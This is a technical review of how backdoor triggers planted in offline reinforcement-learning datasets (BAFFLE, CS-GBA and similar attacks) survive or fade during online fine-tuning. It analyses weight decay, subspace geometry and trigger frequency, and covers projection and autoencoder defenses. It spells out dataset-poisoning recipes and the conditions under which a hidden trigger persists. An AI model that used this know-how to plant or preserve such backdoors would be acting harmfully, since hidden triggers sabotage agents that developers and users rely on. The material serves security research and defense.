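# Survival of backdoor triggers through offline-to-online reinforcement learning fine-tuning

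## Offline training, online fine-tuning and planted triggers

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, in two stages. In the offline stage, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that someone else recorded. In the online stage, it learns from the results of its own actions in its environment. Offline training reduces the need for practice that may be slow, expensive or dangerous, and online fine-tuning can improve the agent beyond the behavior recorded in the dataset. However, whoever supplies the dataset can alter it to plant a backdoor, a learned link between a trigger (some pattern in what the agent observes) and a behavior the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the agent behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Online fine-tuning may remove the backdoor, or it may leave it in place while improving the agent's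 ordinary performance.

A developer who wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk might download walker2d-medium, a public dataset with about a million recorded moments of a mediocre walker, train a controller on it, and then let the controller practice in the simulator for a few hundred thousand steps. Before the download, someone could have altered a tenth of the records so that the controller makes the robot stumble whenever three of its velocity readings take particular values. The practice will probably make the robot walk faster, but it is much less obvious that the controller will unlearn the stumble.

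### States, rewards and critics

At each time step the agent receives a state, here 17 numbers for the positions, angles and velocities of the robot's parts, and responds with an action, here six joint torques. The environment then returns a reward, a number that is higher when the robot makes better progress, and moves to the next state. A transition is one record of state, action, reward and next state. An episode is a run from the start to a fall or a time limit. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network.

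Researchers train the agent to get a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each time step, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. For evaluation, researchers usually set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

The agent acts on an observation, meaning the readings it receives, rather than on the physical state. In the walking task, the readings normally match the physical state. A trigger changes a few readings without moving the robot's body, so the two no longer match. Below, "triggered state" means an observation that contains the trigger.

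Most of the algorithms at issue also learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The network that estimates it is the critic. Training reduces the squared gap between two quantities:

Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. The right-hand side combines one reward from the data with the critic's estimate of all later rewards. Training then shifts the policy toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. Rewards therefore affect behavior through the critic, and a false reward in the data can affect it in the same way.

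### Why offline methods stay close to their data

When the dataset is fixed, the policy's chosen action π(s′) may not appear in the data for that state, so the critic has to extrapolate its value. Some of these estimates will be too high and others too low, but the policy is trained to pick high-value actions and so picks the overestimated ones. The update then carries these errors into the values of earlier states. An agent training online would try the overestimated action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't do this. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of the later online stage to such value errors.

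Offline algorithms therefore hold the policy near the recorded behavior. One of the simplest, TD3+BC, trains the policy to minimize

−Q(s, π(s)) + α(π(s) − a)²

where a is the action in the dataset and α sets the strength of the pull toward it. Other algorithms reach a similar end differently. CQL lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data, BCQ restricts the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones, and IQL avoids evaluating unseen actions at all. These safeguards assume an honest dataset, as Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CS-GBA*. If the altered records pair a trigger with a harmful action, that action counts as recorded behavior, and the imitation term in TD3+BC pulls the policy toward it.

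Once the agent collects its own data, the critic can learn from real rewards for the actions the policy prefers. This helps correct its overestimates, and the developer can loosen the restraint. The training data also shift abruptly from what someone else collected to the agent's own recent experience. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of continual learning. The environment stays the same, but the agent may forget useful things as it adapts. Many fine-tuning techniques are designed to prevent that forgetting, but the owner of a poisoned agent would want it to forget the backdoor.

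### One run, step by step

In outline, an offline algorithm turns the dataset into a starting policy, and an online algorithm improves that policy through interaction. A typical run goes like this:

1. The developer trains a policy and a critic on the dataset alone. Shin and colleagues use a million gradient steps, each on a small batch of transitions.
2. The developer carries both networks over to an online algorithm. An agent pre-trained with TD3+BC, for instance, continues with TD3, the same method without the imitation term.
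3. The policy acts in the environment, usually with some random variation so that it tries more than one action. Each step yields a new transition. Some developers let a few thousand accumulate before the first update; Li and colleagues test a warm-up of 5,000.
4. The new transitions go into the replay buffer, the store from which the algorithm draws its training batches. The buffer can start empty or with the offline dataset already in it, a choice with consequences of its own when the dataset is poisoned.
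5. The algorithm draws a batch, moves the critic toward its targets and the policy toward actions with high estimated value, and goes back to collecting.

Li and colleagues run this loop for 500,000 environment steps with one update per step. Shin and colleagues run theirs for 300,000 steps, with five updates per step on the walking tasks.

The gains from online fine-tuning can be large. The trajectories in the walker2d-medium dataset average 0.62 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Li and colleagues trained policies on this dataset with two offline algorithms, and they scored 0.74 and 0.85. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, TD3 reached about 1.04 on the same task after the online stage, and their own method, which trains an additional critic early in that stage, reached 1.16. The online stage clearly changes much of the agent's behavior in the states it visits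 while walking.

How much survives the transfer in step 2 varies. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compares a pre-trained critic with a randomly initialized one, using the same pre-trained policy for both on each of six simulated robot-arm tasks. The pre-trained critic brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. The paper's explanation is that the offline critic estimates the value of actions under the old policy, while fine-tuning needs values for the better policy it is heading toward. False rewards can leave traces in both the policy and the critic. A developer who discards the critic also discards any value it had attached to the planted action, but the policy enters the online stage with its response to the trigger intact.

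### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024) is the standard demonstration that a dataset alone can carry a backdoor into an agent. The attacker can edit and publish a dataset, and later make the trigger appear to the deployed agent, but cannot touch the training process and needs no access to the environment. Other attacks start from the finished model. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor to trained models such as Decision Transformer, which treat control as sequence prediction. A poisoned dataset has a wider reach because it affects anyone who trains on it, whatever the algorithm.

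The attacker first needs to know which actions do harm. The lowest-reward actions in the dataset may not be very harmful, because a fairly competent policy usually produced the data. Lowering the reward of good actions would make the agent less likely to take them in triggered states, but would not steer it toward any particular alternative. Gong and colleagues therefore run an ordinary offline algorithm with its objective reversed, so that it learns to minimize return. This policy supplies a harmful action for any state.

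They then pick a random share of the transitions, the poisoning rate, and rewrite each one. They add the trigger to the observation, substitute the harmful policy's action, and raise the reward to the 75th percentile of all rewards in the dataset. In the three robot tasks the trigger consists of three velocity readings set to their median values. In a driving task with camera images it is a white patch of four by four pixels in a corner. For the walking robot, one transition might change as follows (the numbers are invented):

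| Part of the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three velocity readings | 1.7, −0.6, 3.2 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.3 (the medians) |
| Other 14 readings | as recorded | unchanged |
| Action | torques that kept the robot walking | torques from the return-minimizing policy |
| Reward | 2.6 | 3.9 (the 75th percentile) |

In the poisoned training data, a harmful action is paired with a good reward only when the trigger is present. The algorithm learns to walk from the remaining records. Gong and colleagues set the reward at the 75th percentile rather than the maximum because it is high enough to mislead the algorithm but common enough not to stand out.

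### Measuring the planted response

Clean return is the return that an agent earns without the trigger, and triggered return is what it earns when the trigger appears during the episode. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, combine the two in an explicit formula:

performance drop = (clean return − triggered return) / |clean return|

An agent with a clean return of 3,000 and a triggered return of 900 has a performance drop of 70%.

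Attack success rate, the usual measure for image classifiers, is the share of triggered trials in which the planted behavior occurs. Offline reinforcement learning often lacks a clear criterion for success. BAFFLE's attacker, for example, wants a low return and does not care how the robot fails. If an attack plants a specific action and the robot's torques are continuous, someone has to decide how close to that action counts as success. Researchers therefore report most results in this field as drops in performance.

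A performance drop can mislead when training continues, because it is a percentage of the clean return, which also changes. Suppose further training raises the clean return in the example to 4,500 while the triggered return stays at 900. The drop grows from 70% to 80%, although the agent does no worse under the trigger than before. If the triggered return rises to 1,350, the drop is still 70%, although the agent now earns 50% more under the trigger. Wang and colleagues observed this effect in a study of backdoors that surface when a developer deletes certain training records on request. One of their walking agents had almost the same triggered return before and after the deletion (1,822 and 1,777), but its clean return rose from 1,716 to 2,654, so the drop went from −6% to 33%. They recommend reporting the raw returns alongside the percentage. Studies of online fine-tuning need the raw returns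 because the purpose of fine-tuning is to raise the clean return.

The drop in performance can also shrink while the success rate stays the same. A fine-tuned robot might still make the planted movement every time but perform better than before because practice has taught it to recover its balance afterwards. A smaller drop would then be weak evidence that the link between trigger and action had weakened.

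### The attack before any fine-tuning

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for four tasks and trained agents with nine offline algorithms on each. The tasks were three simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D) and Carla-Lane, in which the agent keeps a car in its lane. The poisoning cost the agents 3.4% of their clean performance on average, most of it in Hopper. The trigger cost them far more:

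| Task | Loss of clean performance from poisoning | Drop, 5-step trigger | Drop, 20-step trigger | Drop, about 20 trigger steps spread over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 44.2% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 10.5% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 26.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 22.4% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

A full robot episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a 20-step trigger covers 2% of it. Twenty separate one-step triggers do much less damage, presumably because a walking robot can recover from a single bad movement more easily than from twenty in a row.

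Odd sensor readings can disrupt an agent that has no backdoor, so Gong and colleagues also tested the triggers on agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared at every twentieth step, these agents lost 3.3% on average, while the poisoned agents lost 27.4%. Most of the drop therefore comes from what the poisoned agents learned from the altered records.

The 20-step trigger reduced the performance of every algorithm. Averaged over the four tasks, the drop ranged from 44.0% for SAC-off, an adaptation of an online algorithm to fixed data, to 65.3% for PLAS-P, which confines its policy to a learned space of plausible actions. CQL (49.5%), IQL (53.0%) and TD3+BC (61.9%) fell in between. SAC-off's average was pulled down by its Hopper agent, which lost only 0.4% but performed poorly even without the trigger, scoring 496 compared with more than 3,500 for the best poisoned agents. The low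 average is therefore not evidence that SAC-off resists the trigger, and in the driving task it lost 94.0%.

Gong and colleagues calculate the percentages in *BAFFLE* after rescaling each task's returns so that their deliberately bad agent scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1. The results therefore differ from the plain performance drop defined above. For the walking agent trained with TD3+BC, whose return fell from 2,946 to 796, the plain drop is 73.0% and the rescaled drop is 76.5%. The two measures differ more when returns are near zero. The PLAS-P driving agent's return fell from −34 to −104, a plain drop of 206% but a rescaled drop of 64.2%. All these figures were measured before further training, which changed them only slightly in a follow-up test that used clean recorded data and no live practice.

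Later attacks need less altered data. CS-GBA, which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, changes 5% of the records. BAFFLE selects transitions at random, while CS-GBA selects those on which a critic's predictions are most wrong, since these have the most influence on training. On Walker2D with CQL, a CS-GBA agent's return fell from a clean 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. The return of a BAFFLE agent with twice as much poisoned data fell from 3,402 to 1,336. CS-GBA's advantage is uneven. With the trigger at every twentieth step, its agent earned 3,166, a drop of 8%. In Hopper, when the trigger appeared in 20-step bursts, BAFFLE did slightly more damage than CS-GBA to agents trained with BCQ and, after adjusting for clean return, considerably less to those trained with IQL.

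 In plain percentages, the IQL agents there lost 14% under BAFFLE and 22% under CS-GBA.

The comparison also shows that the measured drop in return can depend on who runs the experiment. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt BAFFLE at its original 10% poisoning rate and tested it on Walker2D with the same 20-step trigger. As a share of clean return, the drops were 53% for CQL, 56% for IQL and 59% for BCQ in the original experiments, but 36%, 33% and 2% in the rebuilt version. Differences in implementation may explain the gap, and researchers who propose a rival attack have little reason to tune the old one. A published drop therefore cannot serve as the baseline for someone else's fine-tuning experiment. If a BCQ agent loses 2% after fine-tuning, it might have lost 59% before, or only 2%, and only a measurement on that same agent just before the online stage can show which.

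## The argument that online updates do not reach the trigger

The main reason to expect a backdoor to survive online fine-tuning is that the agent gets no practice in the situations where the backdoor acts. The argument has three premises:

1. Online updates use only states that the agent visits.
2. The agent visits triggered states rarely or never.
3. Training on other states leaves the response to the trigger unchanged.

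If all three are true, the backdoor survives no matter how long the fine-tuning lasts or how much the agent improves at its ordinary task.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this argument in *BACKDOORL*. They planted backdoors in agents that play two-player physical games, such as sumo between simulated humanoids. The trigger is an action by the opponent (standing still, in the main tests) that makes the agent try to lose as fast as it can. Retraining on 1,000 normal games did not remove the backdoor. They conjecture that such training can strengthen the winning policy but cannot make the agent completely forget the failing one, because the trigger action is "seldom seen in a normal trajectory". They did not test this against other explanations. Normal games could also provide some correction, since an ordinary opponent may stand still for a moment too.

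For two simple kinds of policy, the conclusion follows mathematically.

### A policy stored as a table

Suppose the agent chooses among a few actions and stores its policy as a table with one row per state. The entry θ(s, a) is its preference for action a in state s, and a standard formula turns preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

Every quantity on the right comes from row s, so the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to an entry in any other row is zero. Policy-gradient methods build their updates from these derivatives, averaged over the states in the training batch, so a batch changes only the rows of states that appear in it. If a triggered state never appears, its row stays the same as it was at the end of offline training, regardless of the number of updates.

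The same is true of a table of Q-values. After each step, Q-learning replaces Q(s, a) with

Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where η is the learning rate. The calculation uses the next state's values but changes only the entry for the state and action that the agent just tried.

This proof covers the planted action, not the triggered return, which can still rise if practice improves the agent's recovery afterwards.

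The proof also requires that the agent *never* visits the triggered state. Each Q-learning update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old value. With η = 0.1, 50 updates keep 0.9⁵⁰ of it, or about 0.5%. An agent that visited the triggered state once every 10,000 steps and took the planted action each time would make those 50 updates in 500,000 steps.

Such a table would be too large to use for the walking robot, because dividing each of its 17 readings into ten intervals would require 10¹⁷ rows. Practical agents instead compute their actions from parameters that all states share, so an update made in one state can change the response in another.

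### A linear policy with an unused input

The simplest policy with shared parameters is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

a = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

By the chain rule, the gradient of any training loss L with respect to the weights is (∂L/∂a)x. If an input is zero in every clean state, the gradient for its weight is also zero in those states, so training on them cannot change that weight. This holds whether the loss comes from imitation or from a critic, because both affect the weights only through the action.

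Take two inputs and weights w = (1, −3). The second input is the trigger, which is 0 in clean states and 1 when the attacker switches it on. In the clean state x = (2, 0) the agent's action is 2. With the trigger it receives (2, 1), and its action is −1. Now suppose that practice shows the best clean action to be 3, and that training minimizes ½(a − 3)². The gradient in the clean state is (−2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, training has these effects:

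| Stage | Weights | Clean action | Triggered action | Offset due to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (1, −3) | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| After one update | (1.2, −3) | 2.4 | −0.6 | −3 |
| After many updates | (1.5, −3) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The offset stays exactly −3, so the triggered action moves with the clean one. Whether the backdoor has survived depends on what the poisoner wanted. If the aim was the specific action −1, fine-tuning has removed the backdoor, and a strict attack success rate would fall to zero. If the aim was to push the agent three units away from the right action, the backdoor is as strong as before. Premise 3 is too strong even here, because training on clean states changes the triggered action while preserving the trigger's effect relative to clean behavior.

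Most of these algorithms use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. If the developer carries those averages over from poisoned offline training, they can move the trigger weight for a few dozen updates. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and Adam's usual settings, the total movement is typically below 0.003, which is negligible next to a weight of −3.

### Weight decay

Many training recipes also pull all weights toward zero, whether or not the data give a reason to. This is weight decay. In AdamW, a common variant of Adam, each step consists of two separate updates, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes: a gradient update, and then a decay update that multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Clean gradients keep pushing useful weights back up. The trigger weight in the linear example gets no such push,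 so after t updates its offset is

−3 × (1 − ηλ)^t

The default λ in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is 0.01. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ηλ is 3 × 10⁻⁶:

| Updates | Share of the offset remaining | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 74% | −2.22 |
| 300,000 | 41% | −1.22 |
| 500,000 | 22% | −0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | −0.15 |
| 1,500,000 | 1% | −0.03 |

These training lengths are realistic. Li and colleagues run 500,000 online updates, and Shin and colleagues run 1.5 million in their walking experiments. The learning rate matters as much as the length. At 10⁻³, 100,000 updates would leave 37% of the offset instead of 74%. If the learning rate fell to zero along a cosine curve, as it does in some training recipes, a million updates would leave 22% instead of 5%.

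The use of weight decay varies, so a developer can't assume that a training run applies it. *Sparse-Reg* (2025) uses AdamW with the default decay of 0.01 when it tests weight decay, but its standard settings for TD3+BC, IQL and two other offline algorithms specify plain Adam. *AWAC* (2020), an early offline-to-online method, applies a decay of 10⁻⁴ to the policy and none to the critic. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains all its agents with AdamW. However, AdamW can also run without decay, and *ABC* (2026), which trains language models with reinforcement learning, sets the decay to zero for its AdamW baselines.

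How the software applies weight decay can matter more than the decay's strength. Some recipes add a penalty on large weights to the loss instead of shrinking the weights in a separate step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size. For an unused input, the penalty is the only source of gradient, so the division cancels out the penalty's strength. The weight then moves toward zero by almost the full learning rate per update, however small the penalty. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight of −3 would be close to zero after roughly 10,000 updates. *AWAC*'s decay of 10⁻⁴, applied as a separate step at the same learning rate, would leave 97% of that weight after a million updates.

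*Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind with Adam in both its offline and online stages. It also lowers the learning rate for fine-tuning to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, depending on the animal. At those rates, the weight in the example would need between 300,000 and 30 million updates to reach zero.

### Directions that clean states never use

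A trigger can survive training even when it uses the same inputs as clean observations. Suppose a robot's second sensor always reads twice the first, so every clean observation is a multiple of (1, 2). Every plain gradient update is then also a multiple of (1, 2). A trigger that adds (2, −1) to the readings is perpendicular to these updates, since 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the updates don't change its offset.

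More generally, the clean observations span a subspace, the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. Plain gradient updates to a linear policy stay inside that subspace, so they cannot change the offset of a trigger perpendicular to it. If the trigger is partly inside the subspace, the updates can change the offset only through that part.

This version of the result can fail under Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. In the two-sensor example, Adam would turn gradients proportional to (1, 2) into updates proportional to (1, 1), which change the response to the trigger because 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The version with an unused input still holds, because the weight on an input that is always zero has a zero gradient, and scaling leaves it at zero.

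Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, built a defense on the same geometry. Their user has downloaded a backdoored policy and cannot afford to retrain it, but can run it for a while in an environment with no attacker. The defense works as follows:

1. Collect observations from clean runs and compute their covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together.
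2. Keep the d directions in which the observations vary most. These span the "safe subspace" E.
3. At every later step, project the observation onto E, which deletes any part of it perpendicular to E, and give the result to the policy.

For a clean observation s and a trigger f perpendicular to E,

Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f) = Proj(s)

The policy therefore receives the same input with and without the trigger. In the linear example, projection turns (2, 1) back into (2, 0).

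Bharti and colleagues prove that the protected policy performs nearly as well under attack as the best policy does in a clean environment. They take it as given that the backdoored policy acts optimally in clean states, and they make three further assumptions:

- **Bounded clean states.** Clean observations stay within a fixed distance of zero in the directions outside E, and extreme observations are very rare overall.
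- **A smooth policy.** For some constant L, the action probabilities in any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.
- **A trigger outside the safe subspace.** The attacker can add only vectors perpendicular to E, and the triggered observations have a bounded average size.

Under these assumptions, the loss in discounted return is, with high probability, at most

L√V / (1 − γ)² + ε

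Here V is the total variance of clean observations in the discarded directions, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the user collects more clean data. The bound is loose unless V is very small. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in discounted return, so the bound is informative only when L√V is below 0.01.

Their experiment with the Atari game Boxing closely matches the linear example. The agent observes 32 bytes of the game's memory, one of which is always zero in clean play. The trigger sets that byte to 255, and the agent then walks up to its opponent and gets punched. In Breakout, where the agent sees the screen, the trigger is a six-by-six-pixel square in a corner. In both games projection restored the triggered return to its clean level, using no more than 24 clean samples in Boxing but thousands in Breakout.

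Bharti and colleagues did no further training, so their results do not measure whether triggers survive it. But their geometry implies that, for a linear policy and plain gradient descent, training on clean states cannot correct the response to a trigger perpendicular to all of those states. For the same reason, a defender can remove such a trigger by projecting inputs onto the subspace that clean states span, without changing the policy's behavior on them. The projection does not remove a trigger inside that subspace, but clean training may be able to correct the policy's response to it.

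Clean states vary slightly along some directions, which fall between these cases. If a linear policy trains on squared error and the correct action is a linear function of the inputs, the error in a weight along such a direction is multiplied by 1 − ησ² at each update, where σ² is the average squared size of the clean observations along that direction. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and σ² = 0.01, the error shrinks at the same rate as in the weight-decay table, so 5% of it remains after a million updates. At a variance of 10⁻¹⁰, the cutoff Bharti and colleagues used in their experiments, a million updates would barely reduce the error.

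### New combinations of familiar features

A state that the agent never visits can still lie in the subspace that clean states span. For example, a control panel may have two warning lights that never come on together. The clean observations include (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the trigger is (1, 1). A linear policy's response to the trigger is w₁ + w₂. Training on either light alone changes this response, although the agent never sees both on at once. Premise 2 is therefore true in this example, but premise 3 is false. Showing that the agent never encounters a trigger during exploration doesn't show that training leaves the backdoor unchanged.

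Poisoners can build triggers that are practically impossible in normal play. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a Breakout agent whose trigger is a missing tile in the wall. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, but the rules of the game make this gap practically impossible. A defense that projects images onto a safe subspace left the gap in place, and the agent's triggered return did not recover. Using more clean samples did not help, and changing the size of the subspace made little difference.

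BAFFLE's trigger for the walking robot also uses familiar features. The three velocity readings it alters vary constantly during clean walking. The linear proof doesn't cover this trigger, because fine-tuning keeps adjusting the weights attached to those readings. Only the combination of the three values and their mismatch with the robot's other readings are unusual.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how much the overlap matters for the projection defense. They planted backdoors in controllers for mobile phone networks using four published attacks. Each observation consists of 160 numbers, and the safe subspace has 20 dimensions. When they confined the triggers to directions outside that subspace, projection recovered all of the lost return for all four attacks. They then let the triggers alter the same network readings that the controller relies on. For each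 trigger, they calculated the length of its part outside the safe subspace as a share of its total length:

| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered by projection | Lost return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

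Uddin and colleagues trained the autoencoder, a neural network, to reconstruct clean observations. Its success suggests that clean observations occupy a small, curved region within their subspace. The Q-Incept and TrojDRL triggers move an observation away from that region but keep it largely inside the subspace. So a trigger can look very different from anything seen in clean fine-tuning and still depend on weights that clean fine-tuning changes. Four attacks on one simulated network are too few to establish a general pattern. The experiment also tested a filter on the controller's inputs and involved no fine-tuning.

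### Retained data, fresh weights and deeper networks

Premise 1 fails when the developer keeps training on the offline dataset. The batches then contain states that the agent never visited online, including triggered ones if the dataset is poisoned. A current example is *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, which fills half of each critic batch with recorded demonstrations and half with new data. If a poisoner had altered a tenth of those demonstrations, about one record in twenty in every batch would carry the trigger. The argument would no longer apply, but the backdoor might well survive because the agent would keep training on triggered records.

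A developer can also discard the policy's weights, so that no untouched trigger weights remain. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) proposes REFIT, which does this when online training begins. REFIT creates a new policy network with random weights and trains it for 100,000 updates to copy the old policy's actions on states from the offline dataset. Half of the new network's units usually stay frozen during the copying, but all of them train during the 300,000 online steps that follow. REFIT raised total benchmark scores by 35% for agents trained with IQL and by 20% for agents trained with Cal-QL, a relative of CQL, so developers have a reason to adopt it that is unrelated to security.

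In the linear example, suppose the old weights are (1, −3) and the new ones start at (0.1, 0.2). Copying on clean states alone would produce (1, 0.2), without the planted offset of −3, but adding triggered states to the dataset would reproduce (1, −3). Whether the backdoor survives would therefore depend on which states the developer used for copying. Huang and colleagues did not test poisoned data, and a deep network might reproduce some of the trigger response even from clean states.

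Deep networks raise a further difficulty, because they process clean and triggered inputs with many of the same weights. Even an input that is always zero in clean states does not isolate the backdoor. The weights that connect it to the first layer get no gradient, but the signal then passes through later layers that do change. A minimal case adds one shared weight u to the linear example:

a = u(x₁ − 3x₂)

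With u = 1, the trigger's offset is −3. If clean practice raises u to 1.5, the clean action in the state x = (2, 0) improves from 2 to 3, as before, but the offset grows to −4.5. If a different task lowers u to 0.5, the offset shrinks to −1.5. In both cases the agent never encounters the trigger, and the weight of −3 stays the same.

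## How often online exploration meets the trigger, and what the agent then learns

According to premise 2, an agent training online rarely or never visits triggered states. This is certain for triggers that the environment cannot produce. For other triggers, it depends on the environment, the other agents in it, and how closely a state must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. A visit weakens the planted behavior only if that behavior earns less reward than the alternatives, and even then one visit may change very little.

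### Triggers the environment cannot produce

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, distinguish "simple" triggers, which are patterns in observations that the environment cannot produce, from "in-distribution" triggers, which are patterns in observations that it can. For the Atari game Boxing, they built a simple trigger that grays out the top left corner of the screen. The agent averaged 52 points in clean games and −60 with the corner grayed out. The unmodified game never draws that corner gray, so an agent that practices on it never encounters the trigger and has no chance to correct its response, however long it plays.

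The white patch that BAFFLE adds to a corner of the camera images in the driving task is the same kind of trigger. However, a camera can record glare or a white van in that corner, and a backdoor might respond to something that resembles the patch.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) shows why an attacker would want a trigger outside Ω. In its attack, the attacker alters observations and rewards while the agent trains online. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the normal environment, since otherwise the planted rewards would conflict with the true ones. In practice, according to the paper, such states need only be "sufficiently rare". During fine-tuning without the attacker, the agent receives only true rewards, which work against the planted response in any triggered states that occur normally.

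The same work also suggests that an agent can learn a lot from rare events, since Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors by altering less than 0.05% of the agent's observations. But encountering the trigger at a similar rate with unaltered rewards may not remove a backdoor, because the attacker chose rewards that had a strong effect on learning.

### Rare combinations of ordinary readings

The three median velocities in BAFFLE's robot triggers are each common, but the robot will practically never match all three exactly, because the readings are continuous. The backdoor does not need an exact match. When Gong and colleagues added random noise to the triggers of their 36 poisoned agents, the average drop in performance fell only from 31.0% to 30.4%. The backdoor therefore responds to a band of values around each median, and the robot visits the trigger on any step when all three readings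 fall inside their bands.

Suppose that each reading spends 4% of the time in its band, independently of the other two. The chance that all three do so at once is 0.04³, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which gives about 16 visits in 250,000 steps. The 4% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it, because doubling the width of the bands multiplies the visits by about eight:

| Time each reading spends in its band | Chance of all three at once | Expected visits in 250,000 steps |
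|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 4% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| 8% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

Independence is also doubtful, since the readings come from parts of one moving body. If the three readings always entered their bands together, the robot would make 10,000 visits instead of 16. If the readings followed a joint normal distribution with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the chance of finding all three near their medians would rise by a factor of

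1 / √((1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ))

This gives about 23 visits for ρ = 0.5 and 96 for ρ = 0.9.

Walking is rhythmic, however, so a regular gait might produce the trigger on every stride or not at all. If two joints swing a quarter of a cycle out of phase, for example, each joint's velocity passes through its middle value when the other's is at an extreme, so the two are never in their bands together. Visits also tend to cluster, because readings change little from one timestep to the next. Sixteen visits might be five or six passes through the band, and the agent learns nearly the same thing from neighboring timesteps in one pass.

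Several features of online training change the count:

- **Exploration noise.** Random variation in the torques disturbs the rhythm. It can produce combinations that a regular gait never reaches, or break up a combination that used to occur on every stride. It cannot put a patch on a camera image.
- **Novelty bonuses.** Some algorithms add a reward for unfamiliar states, such as β/√N(s), where N(s) counts earlier visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. This draws the agent toward rare combinations if the algorithm counts combinations. If it scores each reading separately, three median values look entirely familiar.
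- **Improvement.** A robot that learns to walk faster has different typical velocities. The medians of a dataset recorded from a mediocre walker may become rarer as fine-tuning proceeds.

A researcher who knows the trigger can replace the estimate with a count from the training logs. That count can overstate how often the backdoor acts, because the backdoor may respond differently to a natural visit than to an attack. An attacker overwrites three readings and leaves the other 14 unchanged, whereas in a natural visit all 17 are consistent. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability (2026)* describes a related problem on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3, where fixed triggers often failed when the attacker could alter the camera images but not the other sensors.

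### Actions of other agents

*BACKDOORL* uses a motionless opponent as the trigger because it looks inconspicuous yet differs from what a normal player does. How often an agent meets this trigger during fine-tuning depends on its opponents, and an opponent who merely hesitates would set off a weak version of the planted behavior. In a race between two four-legged robots, the backdoored agent won 50% of games against a normal opponent, 41% when the opponent stood still for 5 steps, 32% for 10 steps and 17% for 30 steps.

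Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, estimated how often such a trigger occurs in real traffic. They poisoned offline datasets for a simulated self-driving car so that it swerves or brakes when nearby cars perform a certain maneuver, such as two cars passing it at the same moment, one on each side. In recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006, simultaneous passes made up 0.130% of all passing events. For two more complicated maneuvers, they give rougher figures of 0.100% and 0.065%. These percentages are shares of passing events rather than time steps, so a car that other vehicles pass 10,000 times during fine-tuning would meet the simultaneous pass about 13 times.

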